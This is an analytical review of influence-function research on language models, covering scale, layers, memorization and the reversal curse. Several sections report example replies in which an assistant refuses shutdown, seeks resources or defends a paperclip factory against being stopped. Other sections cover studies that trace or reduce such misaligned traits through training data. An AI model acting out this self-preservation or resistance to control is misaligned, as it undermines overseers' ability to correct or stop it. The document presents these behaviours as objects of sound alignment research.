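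## The 2023 findings on which texts influence a language model

Grosse and colleagues drew most of their conclusions about language models by reading the highest-ranked texts for each query. These conclusions depend on whether the right texts rank highest among ten million, not on whether the scores are the right size. The check against the PBRF used random sequences, so it did not establish that the right texts rank highest.

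### Abstraction and model size

In the shutdown query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For the 810-million-parameter model, all 20 of the highest-ranked texts shared short strings of words with this reply but were at most vaguely related to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both texts shared the query's theme of wanting to go on living but little of its wording.

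Other queries gave the same contrast. In one, the reply was a comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The smaller model's top 50 texts all contained words from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the larger model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies. For a maths problem about selling clips, the smaller model's top texts included a legal dispute over the clips on an elevator cable, while the larger model's included worked arithmetic. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly.

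This inference holds only if the rankings are about equally accurate at both sizes. The PBRF check covered models only up to 810 million parameters, and the curvature approximation for the largest model was cruder. The queries may also contribute to the contrast between the two models. A larger assistant wrote the replies, and a small model gives a low probability to an unexpected word such as "Nickelback". Such words account for much of the loss, and probably of its gradient, so texts containing them rank highly. The small model's list may therefore reflect which words it predicts badly as well as how it generalizes.

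Before reading the lists, the researchers also excluded as spurious any text whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because such texts often looked irrelevant. They measured this concentration by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if one token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. The cutoff was two thirds, and they did not determine whether the texts above it were errors or genuine influences. A match on a single shared word could produce the same concentration, so the rule may hide some word matching in the larger models too.

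The rule can exclude many texts. One query pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The example printed for the smallest model, a clear explanation of inflation, scored 0.122. Six other texts scored higher, between 0.151 and 0.19, but the rule apparently excluded them all.

### What the crowdworkers found

In a more systematic check, crowdworkers summarized the six highest-ranked texts for seven queries and three model sizes, including texts that the sparsity rule excluded, and described how each text related to the query. Grosse and colleagues report that the workers found most of the texts relevant. The table gives a rough count, based on the workers' descriptions, of how many of each model's six texts had plainly relevant content.

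| Query | Content counted as relevant | 810 million | 6.4 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet fired without gravity | Physics | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Frodo and Mount Doom | *The Lord of the Rings* | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Measuring inflation | The Consumer Price Index | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| First US president | George Washington | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pay for babysitting | Calculations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Binary search | Program code | 1 | 3 | 6 |
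| Trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness | Artificial intelligence | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 42 | | 18 | 15 | 32 |

The largest model's texts were clearly the most relevant overall, but relevance did not rise steadily with size. The smallest model did as well as the largest on two queries and better on a third. For the query about the first US president, the largest model's top text was about the television series *Doctor Who*. The smallest model's worst list was for the babysitting problem, where a page on German politics came first with a score of 9.9. That score implies that adding the page to the training data would make the completion about 20,000 times as likely, so it is almost certainly an artefact. Some of the apparent growth in abstraction may therefore come from fewer such errors in the largest model's results.

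The instructions encouraged workers to find connections by telling them that the texts may have influenced the chatbot and that some links might be subtle. One worker suggested that website code had influenced the babysitting answer because both contained dollar signs. The workers did not rate randomly chosen texts for comparison, so the study does not show how often they would have found a connection by chance.

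Later work gives the scale finding partial support. Chang and colleagues found that text stating the relevant fact ranked higher with better models. Dai and colleagues, however, used much smaller models and found that the influential sentences matched grammatical patterns more in structure than in vocabulary. Their rankings combined many test sentences, so the wording of any one sentence mattered less. Small models can evidently respond to more than shared words, at least in grammar, and ranking by a single query may exaggerate how much they depend on wording.

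### English texts and translated queries

To test generalization between languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and computed the influence of the same English texts on the translations. The influence almost disappeared in the 810-million-parameter model but grew with model size, which they took as evidence that larger models generalize better between languages.

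This result is connected to the previous one, because the smallest model's top texts for the shutdown query matched English words that do not occur in the Korean version. A text that ranked highly because it contained "continue existing" would lose its influence when the query was translated, even if the model had some other way to transfer knowledge between languages. The test also followed only the ten texts with the most influence on the English version of each query. It shows that these texts keep more of their influence in Korean when the model is larger, but not whether other English texts influence a small model's Korean output.

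### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) report in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that a change in training data generally affects small and large models in similar ways, which seems to contradict the scale finding. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from data-selection methods. They then compared the losses of small models with those of the largest model across the ten datasets, using six tests.

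The losses were highly correlated on most tests, even for 57-million-parameter models that took 175 times less computation to train, and even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. Correlations were weaker on SQuAD (questions about passages) and TriviaQA (general knowledge questions), especially for the smallest models. Ten datasets give only a rough estimate, since even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98.

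Khaddaj and colleagues compared average losses after training on whole datasets, while the 2023 study ranked individual texts for a single query. Training on Wikipedia might improve both a small and a large model's answers to trivia questions, because the small model learns which names are common and the large one learns the facts. The two models' losses would then rise and fall together across datasets, even though different passages mattered most to each. The largest language model in one study was also smaller than the smallest in the other.

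Khaddaj and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they used TRAK to score individual training examples for image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores computed from the largest network predicted its outputs with a linear datamodeling score of 0.21, and scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. The most helpful and most harmful images also looked similar across network sizes. This is some evidence against a general change in influence with scale. But at such low accuracy, two sets of scores can predict the outputs almost equally well and still rank many individual images differently.

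The findings would conflict in practice if someone used the 810-million-parameter model's rankings to choose training data for the 52-billion-parameter one. The closest test in the consistency study used models with 125 to 760 million parameters to select data for a 760-million-parameter model. All the selections beat random choice, but the benefit began to shrink when the smaller model's training computation fell to a quarter of the larger one's. The selections also aimed to improve performance on a whole benchmark, and a smaller model can help with that without identifying the right texts for each question.

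### Layers

For 50 queries, Grosse and colleagues divided the influence of the top 500 texts among nine blocks of layers in the largest model. The blocks contributed about equally on average, but influence was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for maths, code and translation.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" also ranked texts by their influence through only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. One query was a reply in which the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent and gather resources "to survive and thrive". With the upper layers alone, the most influential text was about business organizations that "survive and thrive". With the middle layers, it was an essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch. With the lower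 layers, it was a text that mentioned "fake superintelligent video". The paper concluded that the middle layers account for the most abstract generalization, and that computing influence only for the final layer, as many earlier studies had done, misses important patterns.

Dividing influence among layers this way requires each layer to contribute separately, which EK-FAC assumes by ignoring curvature between layers. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each. Both weights have curvature 1, and the curvature between them is 0.5. If the query's gradient is 1 in the first layer and 0 in the second, and the training text's gradient is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, EK-FAC gives a score of 0. Inverting the full curvature matrix gives −0.5/(1 − 0.25), or about −0.67, which can't be assigned to either layer alone. Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that these cross-layer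 terms can matter, especially late in training.

The damping may also have contributed to the even spread. It was proportional to the average curvature in each layer, so a layer with larger gradients did not automatically count for more. If all the gradients in one layer doubled, the products of gradients, the curvature and the damping would all quadruple, and the layer's contribution would stay the same.

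The study also left out the attention weights, so "evenly" refers only to the MLP layers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, mostly used attention layers instead, in fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and report that these performed about as well as MLP layers. Scores from only every fifth or sixth layer usually had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all the layers, although it was 0.6 to 0.7 on two datasets. This fits the claim that influence is widely spread, but it does not test the claim about the middle layers, because the selected layers came from every depth.

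### Answers and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar scan on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC on the MLP layers to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by influence. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions on tasks it could do reliably. The maths tasks were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and finding the slope of a line for both.

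Documents' influence on the models' answers to one maths question tended to correlate with their influence on answers to others of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Since maths questions of the same type used different numbers, Ruis and colleagues inferred that the models had learned procedures from the documents. The correlation was mostly absent between similarly worded questions that required no reasoning, which is evidence against shared wording as the cause. Some of the correlation seemed to come from the formatting of the reasoning steps.

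They also searched the top 500 documents for the answer to each question. For maths questions, they counted a set of intermediate steps as an answer if the steps together gave the answer.

| Model | Factual answers found | Maths answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, so the fall from 55% to 30% does not show that larger models depend less on text that states the answer. The comparison between facts and maths is also uneven. A search of part of the collection found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a full answer to only one, so the top documents may lack complete maths answers mainly because such answers are rare in the data. Documents containing a needed step were in the data but did not rank highly, which is more informative.

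The evidence that documents describing procedures influence the models is stronger. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. Many influential documents for factual questions stated the answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, which supports the earlier finding on transfer between languages.

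Ruis and colleagues tested the scores by retraining fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, removed the 300 most influential examples and fine-tuned it again with five random seeds. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 23.05 after this removal, compared with 22.45 after removing the examples with the highest gradient similarity and 22.15 after removing random ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning and reading comprehension, removing influential examples also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. These tests support the scoring method but not the particular rankings of pretraining documents, because the researchers did not remove documents and retrain either Cohere model.

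### Role-play as a misaligned AI

Grosse and colleagues examined three replies in which an early assistant behaved like a misaligned AI. In one it refused to be shut down, in another it wanted to gather resources, and in the third it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and to defend its factory against anyone who tried to stop it. For the shutdown reply, the texts ranked most influential on the largest model were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines. For the other two, almost all the top-ranked texts were articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

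The researchers inferred that the model was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data, but at an abstract level, because they found no near-identical sentences. If the replies had come from planning, texts about complex plans might have ranked highly, but the researchers saw none that did. They called this weak evidence against sophisticated planning. They acknowledged that a general planning ability might draw on so many texts that none stands out, but they preferred imitation as the simpler explanation.

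The results from Ruis and colleagues make that caveat more serious. Per unit of information in the model's answer, individual documents usually had less influence on maths questions than on factual ones. A general skill can therefore be harder to detect in the rankings than a remembered fact. But the slope documents show that it can sometimes be detected, so a search for planning texts might have found some if planning had contributed in the same way.

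It is also hard to tell from a text's subject whether a model is imitating or planning. The coffee-robot essay describes a machine that resists being switched off and explains why resistance would serve the machine's goal. A model could learn that fictional AIs tend to say such things, or it could learn the argument itself. The essay would rank highly for influence in either case.

The incomplete scan matters less for this finding, because it could easily have missed the single most influential text but not a common theme such as AI risk. Since the influential texts changed so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far the results applied to the larger assistant that wrote the replies. The crowdworkers did not review any of these three queries, so the interpretation of the top texts rests on the researchers' judgement.

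### The trait or the rest of the reply

Standard influence scores estimate the effect on every word in a reply, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. Kowal and colleagues proposed an alternative that targets the behaviour directly. They started with a direction v in the model's internal activations that earlier research had associated with a trait, such as being "evil". They then replaced the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of v · a(q), where a(q) is the activation for the query. The resulting score estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait:

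score(z) = ∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues compared standard and trait-based scores on a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. To interpret the rankings, they grouped the training examples by features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into recognizable concepts. Groups about legal terms, tax relief and food ranked high under the standard scores, while groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime ranked high under the trait-based scores. The researchers note that the top trait-based group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top standard group, but this ratio means little because one score measures activation and the other measures loss.

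That comparison used one reply, but the retraining tests were broader. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, with harmful examples such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The highest- or lowest-scoring examples were then removed, the models were fine-tuned again, and another language model rated how evil or sycophantic their answers were. The trait-based scores generally gave better control over the behaviour than standard influence function scores. However, removing the examples that the standard scores ranked highest also reduced the traits, so those scores reflected more than incidental details.

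On a real collection of assistant conversations, the advantage was smaller. When the researchers kept a very small share of the data, the standard scores did slightly better, but within the margin of error. Comparing each example's activation with the trait direction did best overall and was about 20 times as fast. With only 5% of the data, this filter matched the full dataset's score for following instructions and reduced the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100.

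These results suggest that some texts may have ranked highly for the 2023 role-play queries because the replies were about AI, not because the replies expressed a wish to survive. One could test this with the influence contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar, comparing the refusal to be shut down with a similar reply that consents. The 2023 study ranked texts by their influence on the original reply alone.

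### Retraining without texts about AI

The best test of whether texts about AI cause such behaviour is to train models without them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described non-human intelligences negatively, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

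The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before it was fine-tuned as an assistant.

| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
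|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without texts about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With added aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets, which supports the claim that a model learns what an AI assistant is like partly from such text. The researchers chose the documents by keyword, so this evidence does not depend on influence scores. Adding misaligned examples had a weaker effect, which did not extend to the textbook scenarios. The reported error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

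The experiment also does not show whether the behaviour comes from imitation or planning, because choosing between two written actions requires little planning, and the removed documents included arguments about AI goals as well as stories. It does not test the influence of the desert story either, because the filter targeted texts about AI and other non-human minds.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models as assistants in the same way. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose misaligned actions in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on texts about aligned AIs. The model with added misaligned examples had behaved worse than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, but it behaved better afterwards. A text that makes a behaviour more likely in a pretrained model can therefore make it less likely in the finished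 assistant, and the 2023 scores cover only the pretrained model.

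## The 2023 findings on memorization, size of influence and word order

Some findings of the 2023 study depend on the size of the influence scores, or on some scores being close to zero, so an accurate ranking is not enough to support them. Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical outputs draw on many training texts and that assistant replies rarely copy any one of them. They also concluded that a text contributes little when it gives the parts of a statement in reverse order. Other researchers have since tested this last conclusion by examining how trained models behave.

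### Many small scores

Grosse and colleagues measured influence in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A score of 1 nat means that adding one copy of the text to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which makes the completion about 2.7 times as likely. A score of 0.1 makes it about 11% more likely.

For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers plotted the 500 highest scores from a scan of over 5 million sequences. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1. The completions contained much more than 1 nat of information (one with a probability of one in a thousand contains 6.9 nats), so the researchers inferred that the model had learned them from many texts combined.

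For most queries, the high scores followed a power law, so the share of sequences scoring above x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ for some exponent a. The power law fitted better than six alternatives, including the exponential. The paper gives an exponent of 2.28 for the shutdown query and describes the fitted distribution as having infinite variance. Using 2.28 in the paper's printed formula would make the variance finite, so 2.28 is probably the exponent of the probability density, which makes a equal to 1.28.

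A power law weakens the claim that no text exceeds 1 nat, because the scan covered only part of the training data. The largest score among n sequences tends to grow in proportion to n^(1/a). With a = 1.28, the largest score would be about six times as high among ten times as many sequences, so a maximum of 0.3 in the scan would suggest about 1.8 in the larger collection. This assumes that the power law holds beyond the scores used to fit it.

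On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million sequences, 1% is 50,000, so even heavily concentrated influence can come from tens of thousands of texts. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it leaves out negative scores. If many small scores are random and the positive and negative ones cancel out, counting only the positive ones inflates the total and understates the importance of the top 1%.

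Saturation, which Akyürek and colleagues suspected in their fact-tracing tests, can also make a score small. Suppose a model learned a quotation from a single training text and now gives the last word a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that one parameter, the log-odds of that word, controls this probability and affects nothing else. The undamped formula gives the text an influence of (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or about 0.11 nats. If a model trained without the text would give the word a probability of 0.001, the text raised the word's log-probability by 6.8 nats.

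A maximum influence below 1 nat is therefore possible whether the model learned from one text or from many. The variety of the top-ranked texts is better evidence that ordinary outputs draw on many sources.

### How damping sets the scale

The size of a score also depends on the damping, λ. The table gives the damped formula's multiplier, 1/(h + λ), for several values of the curvature h. Both h and λ are in units of a layer's mean eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues used λ = 0.1.

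| Curvature | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 91 |

Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes the contribution of a direction with average curvature, but it multiplies the contribution of the flattest direction by about nine. If a score of 0.12 came entirely from directions that flat, it would rise to 1.1, above the 1-nat line.

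Damping helps keep the parameter change small enough for the local approximation to hold (*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, 2024), but it also biases the result (*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, 2025). The size of a score therefore depends partly on how far the formula lets the parameters change. Each value of the damping strength λ defines a different PBRF, so comparing scores with the PBRF cannot show which value gives the right size. Comparing them with the results of retraining could, but nobody has retrained these models to do so.

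Damping affects rankings too. Heo and colleagues varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 on a small image classifier, and the rank correlations for ordinary summed influence changed only somewhat. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect over a wider range. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of one influence method, and the best settings differed between datasets and models. A badly chosen λ can therefore produce a poor ranking, but rankings can also stay stable over a range of λ that considerably changes the size of the estimated influences.

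Scores are also hard to compare between models. For the comic reply about Justin Bieber, the example printed for the 810-million-parameter model scored 2.57, while the example for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.096. For a reply about trading helpfulness against harmlessness, the scores were 0.681 and 0.126. Larger models might spread their learning over more texts, but they also predict many completions better, which shrinks the gradients. Each model's damping also depended on its own eigenvalues.

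### The search for copied text

Grosse and colleagues looked for copying in many assistant replies. They considered the texts selected by the TF-IDF filter most relevant, because a copy shares many words with its source. Apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorization, they found no clear case of a reply copying a whole sentence or following the ideas of a whole paragraph.

This negative result is informative only if the method can detect copying. As a positive control, the researchers scanned unfiltered training data for six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address and the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The highest-ranked texts always contained the exact passage. For famous quotations, all the top 100 texts contained near-identical wording, and this held for every model size tested.

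The control shows that exact copies rank highly when the scan includes them. But famous passages are easy to find because they appear many times in the training data. A scan of 1% of the data would almost certainly include a passage that appears 1,000 times, but would have only a 3% chance of including one that appears three times. The control also used the unfiltered scan, so it did not test whether the TF-IDF filter would have found the source of a copied reply.

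The top text for the Gettysburg Address had an influence score of 0.452, but the top text for the Tolstoy sentence scored only 0.009, even though it quoted the sentence in full. Saturation probably explains the low score. Grosse and colleagues also observed that no single text dominated the influence on ordinary replies. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the Tolstoy result shows that a model can have memorized a sentence even when every copy of it has a low score. Checking the top-ranked texts for shared wording is a better test.

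That inspection could miss a close paraphrase, a translation or a reply assembled from short phrases in many documents. It also could not find memorized text that the model did not produce in the replies examined. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have memorized text in subtler ways than they could detect.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang started instead with training images. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and estimated how much including each image in training changed the models' accuracy on that same image. If models label an image correctly 90% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it is not, they have largely memorized its label.

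Besides outliers and mislabelled images, the networks memorized unusual examples that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test images. A single training example can therefore strongly affect predictions on rare cases, even if predictions on common cases depend on many examples. These networks were image classifiers, so the result does not show how often language models depend on a single text. Still, it explains why a search that starts from ordinary outputs can underestimate memorization, since most outputs do not concern rare cases.

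Evidence from language models also suggests that ordinary answers reveal only part of what a model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the fact, then asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied 95% to 98% of the facts. Without extended reasoning, the two models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when the questions changed the wording and order.

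Supplying a missing name differs from reproducing a passage word for word, so this result does not contradict the 2023 finding about copying. The 2025 result on near-duplicates is more relevant to verbatim memorization. Records with near-duplicates were easier to extract from a model than their self-influence suggested. Given both results, low scores or ordinary replies are not safe evidence that a model has memorized little.

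### Reversing the word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top-ranked texts contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", with the name consistently after the phrase. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote synthetic texts about invented facts, which the model could not already know, and estimated the effect of adding each text to the training data. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and the score measured the effect on the name alone. The table summarizes the results.

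| Synthetic text | Influence |
|---|---|
| Same fact reworded, with the name after the description | Consistently high |
| Name removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Reduced |
| Unrelated text | Near zero |
| Same fact, with the name before the description | Much lower |
| Name first, with the description removed | About the same as the row above |

The last two rows are the most informative. A text that began with "Zorald Pfaff" kept some influence, but removing the description of his office from it left that influence essentially unchanged. The remaining influence therefore came from the name, since any text containing the name would help the model produce it. Judging by the scores, the model would learn nothing from the reversed sentence about who had been president. The pattern was the same for a second invented fact, "Gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium".

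The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translated an English passage into Mandarin, most of the top 100 texts gave English first and Mandarin second. In one example, reversing the order reduced the score from 0.116 to 0.030, which is less than a fourfold drop, though the researchers describe the usual reduction as at least tenfold. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting that from both scores leaves the part due to the pairing, which fell from 0.096 to 0.010, or nearly tenfold.

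These comparisons depend less on the absolute size of the influence estimates than the 1-nat claim does. The texts contain the same information and are compared using the same query, model and damping, so any common error in scale cancels out.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two word orders store information in different layers. The lower layers of a transformer process the words already read, and the upper layers make the detailed prediction of the next word. In "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the lower layers represent the office and the upper layers predict the name. In the reversed sentence, the lower layers represent the name and the upper layers predict the office. Each layer has its own weights, so learning from one order does not directly update the weights used for the other.

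The approximations could produce the same result even if learning did transfer between the two word orders. EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, and the scores leave out the attention weights, so the estimate would miss any transfer that happened through either. The researchers also warned that influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, and that models might learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear effects during training. Testing whether they do requires training a model and observing what it learns.

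### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, ran such a test at about the same time. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts had the name first and 30 had the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements are reversible. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on new questions.

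| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might learn something from the reversed sentence but not enough to answer correctly. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, which is closer to what an influence score predicts. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three at each of four model sizes. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, so there is no sign of a small benefit that the tests were too weak to detect.

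More data, different training settings and another model family, Llama, did not fix the failure to reverse statements learned in training. But the models could reverse a statement in their prompt with nearly perfect accuracy, so they understood the question. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure that year in models trained from scratch, so it does not depend on fine-tuning an existing model.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 was trained on, and the second test used only pairs for which it had named the parent correctly. Web pages also mention the parents of celebrities more often than the children of otherwise unknown people.

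The fine-tuning results confirm the main prediction from the influence scores, that training on one order would not teach the other. They also cover a larger change than the scores do, because the models trained on each fact many times instead of once. This repeated training could have produced nonlinear effects that undermined the prediction, but it did not. A word-matching method could not have made this prediction, since it gives a sentence and its reversal nearly the same score.

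But the experiments do not confirm the numerical sizes of the scores or the explanation involving layers, and they do not test the curvature correction. Berglund and colleagues explain the failure through the gradient alone. They say an update on "A is B" improves the prediction of B from A, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the prediction of A from B. Plain gradient similarity might therefore have led to the same prediction. The two projects used different methods but were not completely separate, since each paper thanks a member of the other team for comments.

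### Current models and the role of order

More recent models still answer reversed questions less accurately, but the gap is smaller. In the Wikipedia tests by Calderon and colleagues, among facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% in the reverse order. Extended reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. The training data probably state many of these facts in both orders, so a smaller gap does not show that the models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one order.

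In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and fail only to recall it. However, a list of choices also lets a model use the original direction. If the question is which band first played at a certain club and "Oasis" is among the choices, the model can start from Oasis and check whether it recalls the club. Extended reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidates and check each one.

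Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the order of the names from the meaning of the relation. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch on invented family relations. After enough examples, a model that had read "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" with over 95% accuracy in the best settings. Answering requires knowing that "father" and "son" are inverses, but A still comes before B. Accuracy fell substantially when the question reversed the order of the names. This pattern matches the influence results, in which rewording a fact preserved its influence as long as the name came last.

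Zhu and colleagues did not find the same failure in diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. The problem therefore seems to come from next-word prediction rather than from a failure to understand relations.

### Remedies and the limits of a local prediction

One remedy is to train on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the training text while keeping chosen parts, such as names, intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

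Another remedy is to hide words and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary next-word training gave nearly 0% accuracy on reversed questions. On the fictitious celebrities, accuracy rose to 45.0% when a 4-billion-parameter model read a partly hidden version of each sentence before predicting the full one. It rose to 86.4% for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. When the researchers never hid the entity that a reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%.

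This supports the view that a model must be trained to predict the answer from the other half of the fact. The two directions also remained far apart in the models' internal activations, as if they were stored separately. That is consistent with Grosse and colleagues' explanation, but it does not show that the separation is between lower and upper layers.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented marriages, always naming the wife before the husband. They then added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which do not state that Bob's wife is Alice. Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from zero to about 50%.

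The result depended heavily on the choice of names and the weight decay. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15 and 55% with 0.30. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The successful version still trained the model to predict the missing name, because the model had to answer "Alice" after a phrase about a wife.

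Ma and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient descent, which tends to favour simple solutions that fit all the training sentences together. They proved that, in a one-layer transformer, training on the original facts alone leaves the reversed answer no more likely than the other names, while adding the identity sentences makes it the most likely answer. An influence estimate adds up the separate effects of individual texts on an already trained model, so it could miss a benefit that arises only when the model learns several kinds of text together. Ma and colleagues did not compute influence scores, so it is unknown whether the scores would have predicted this exception.
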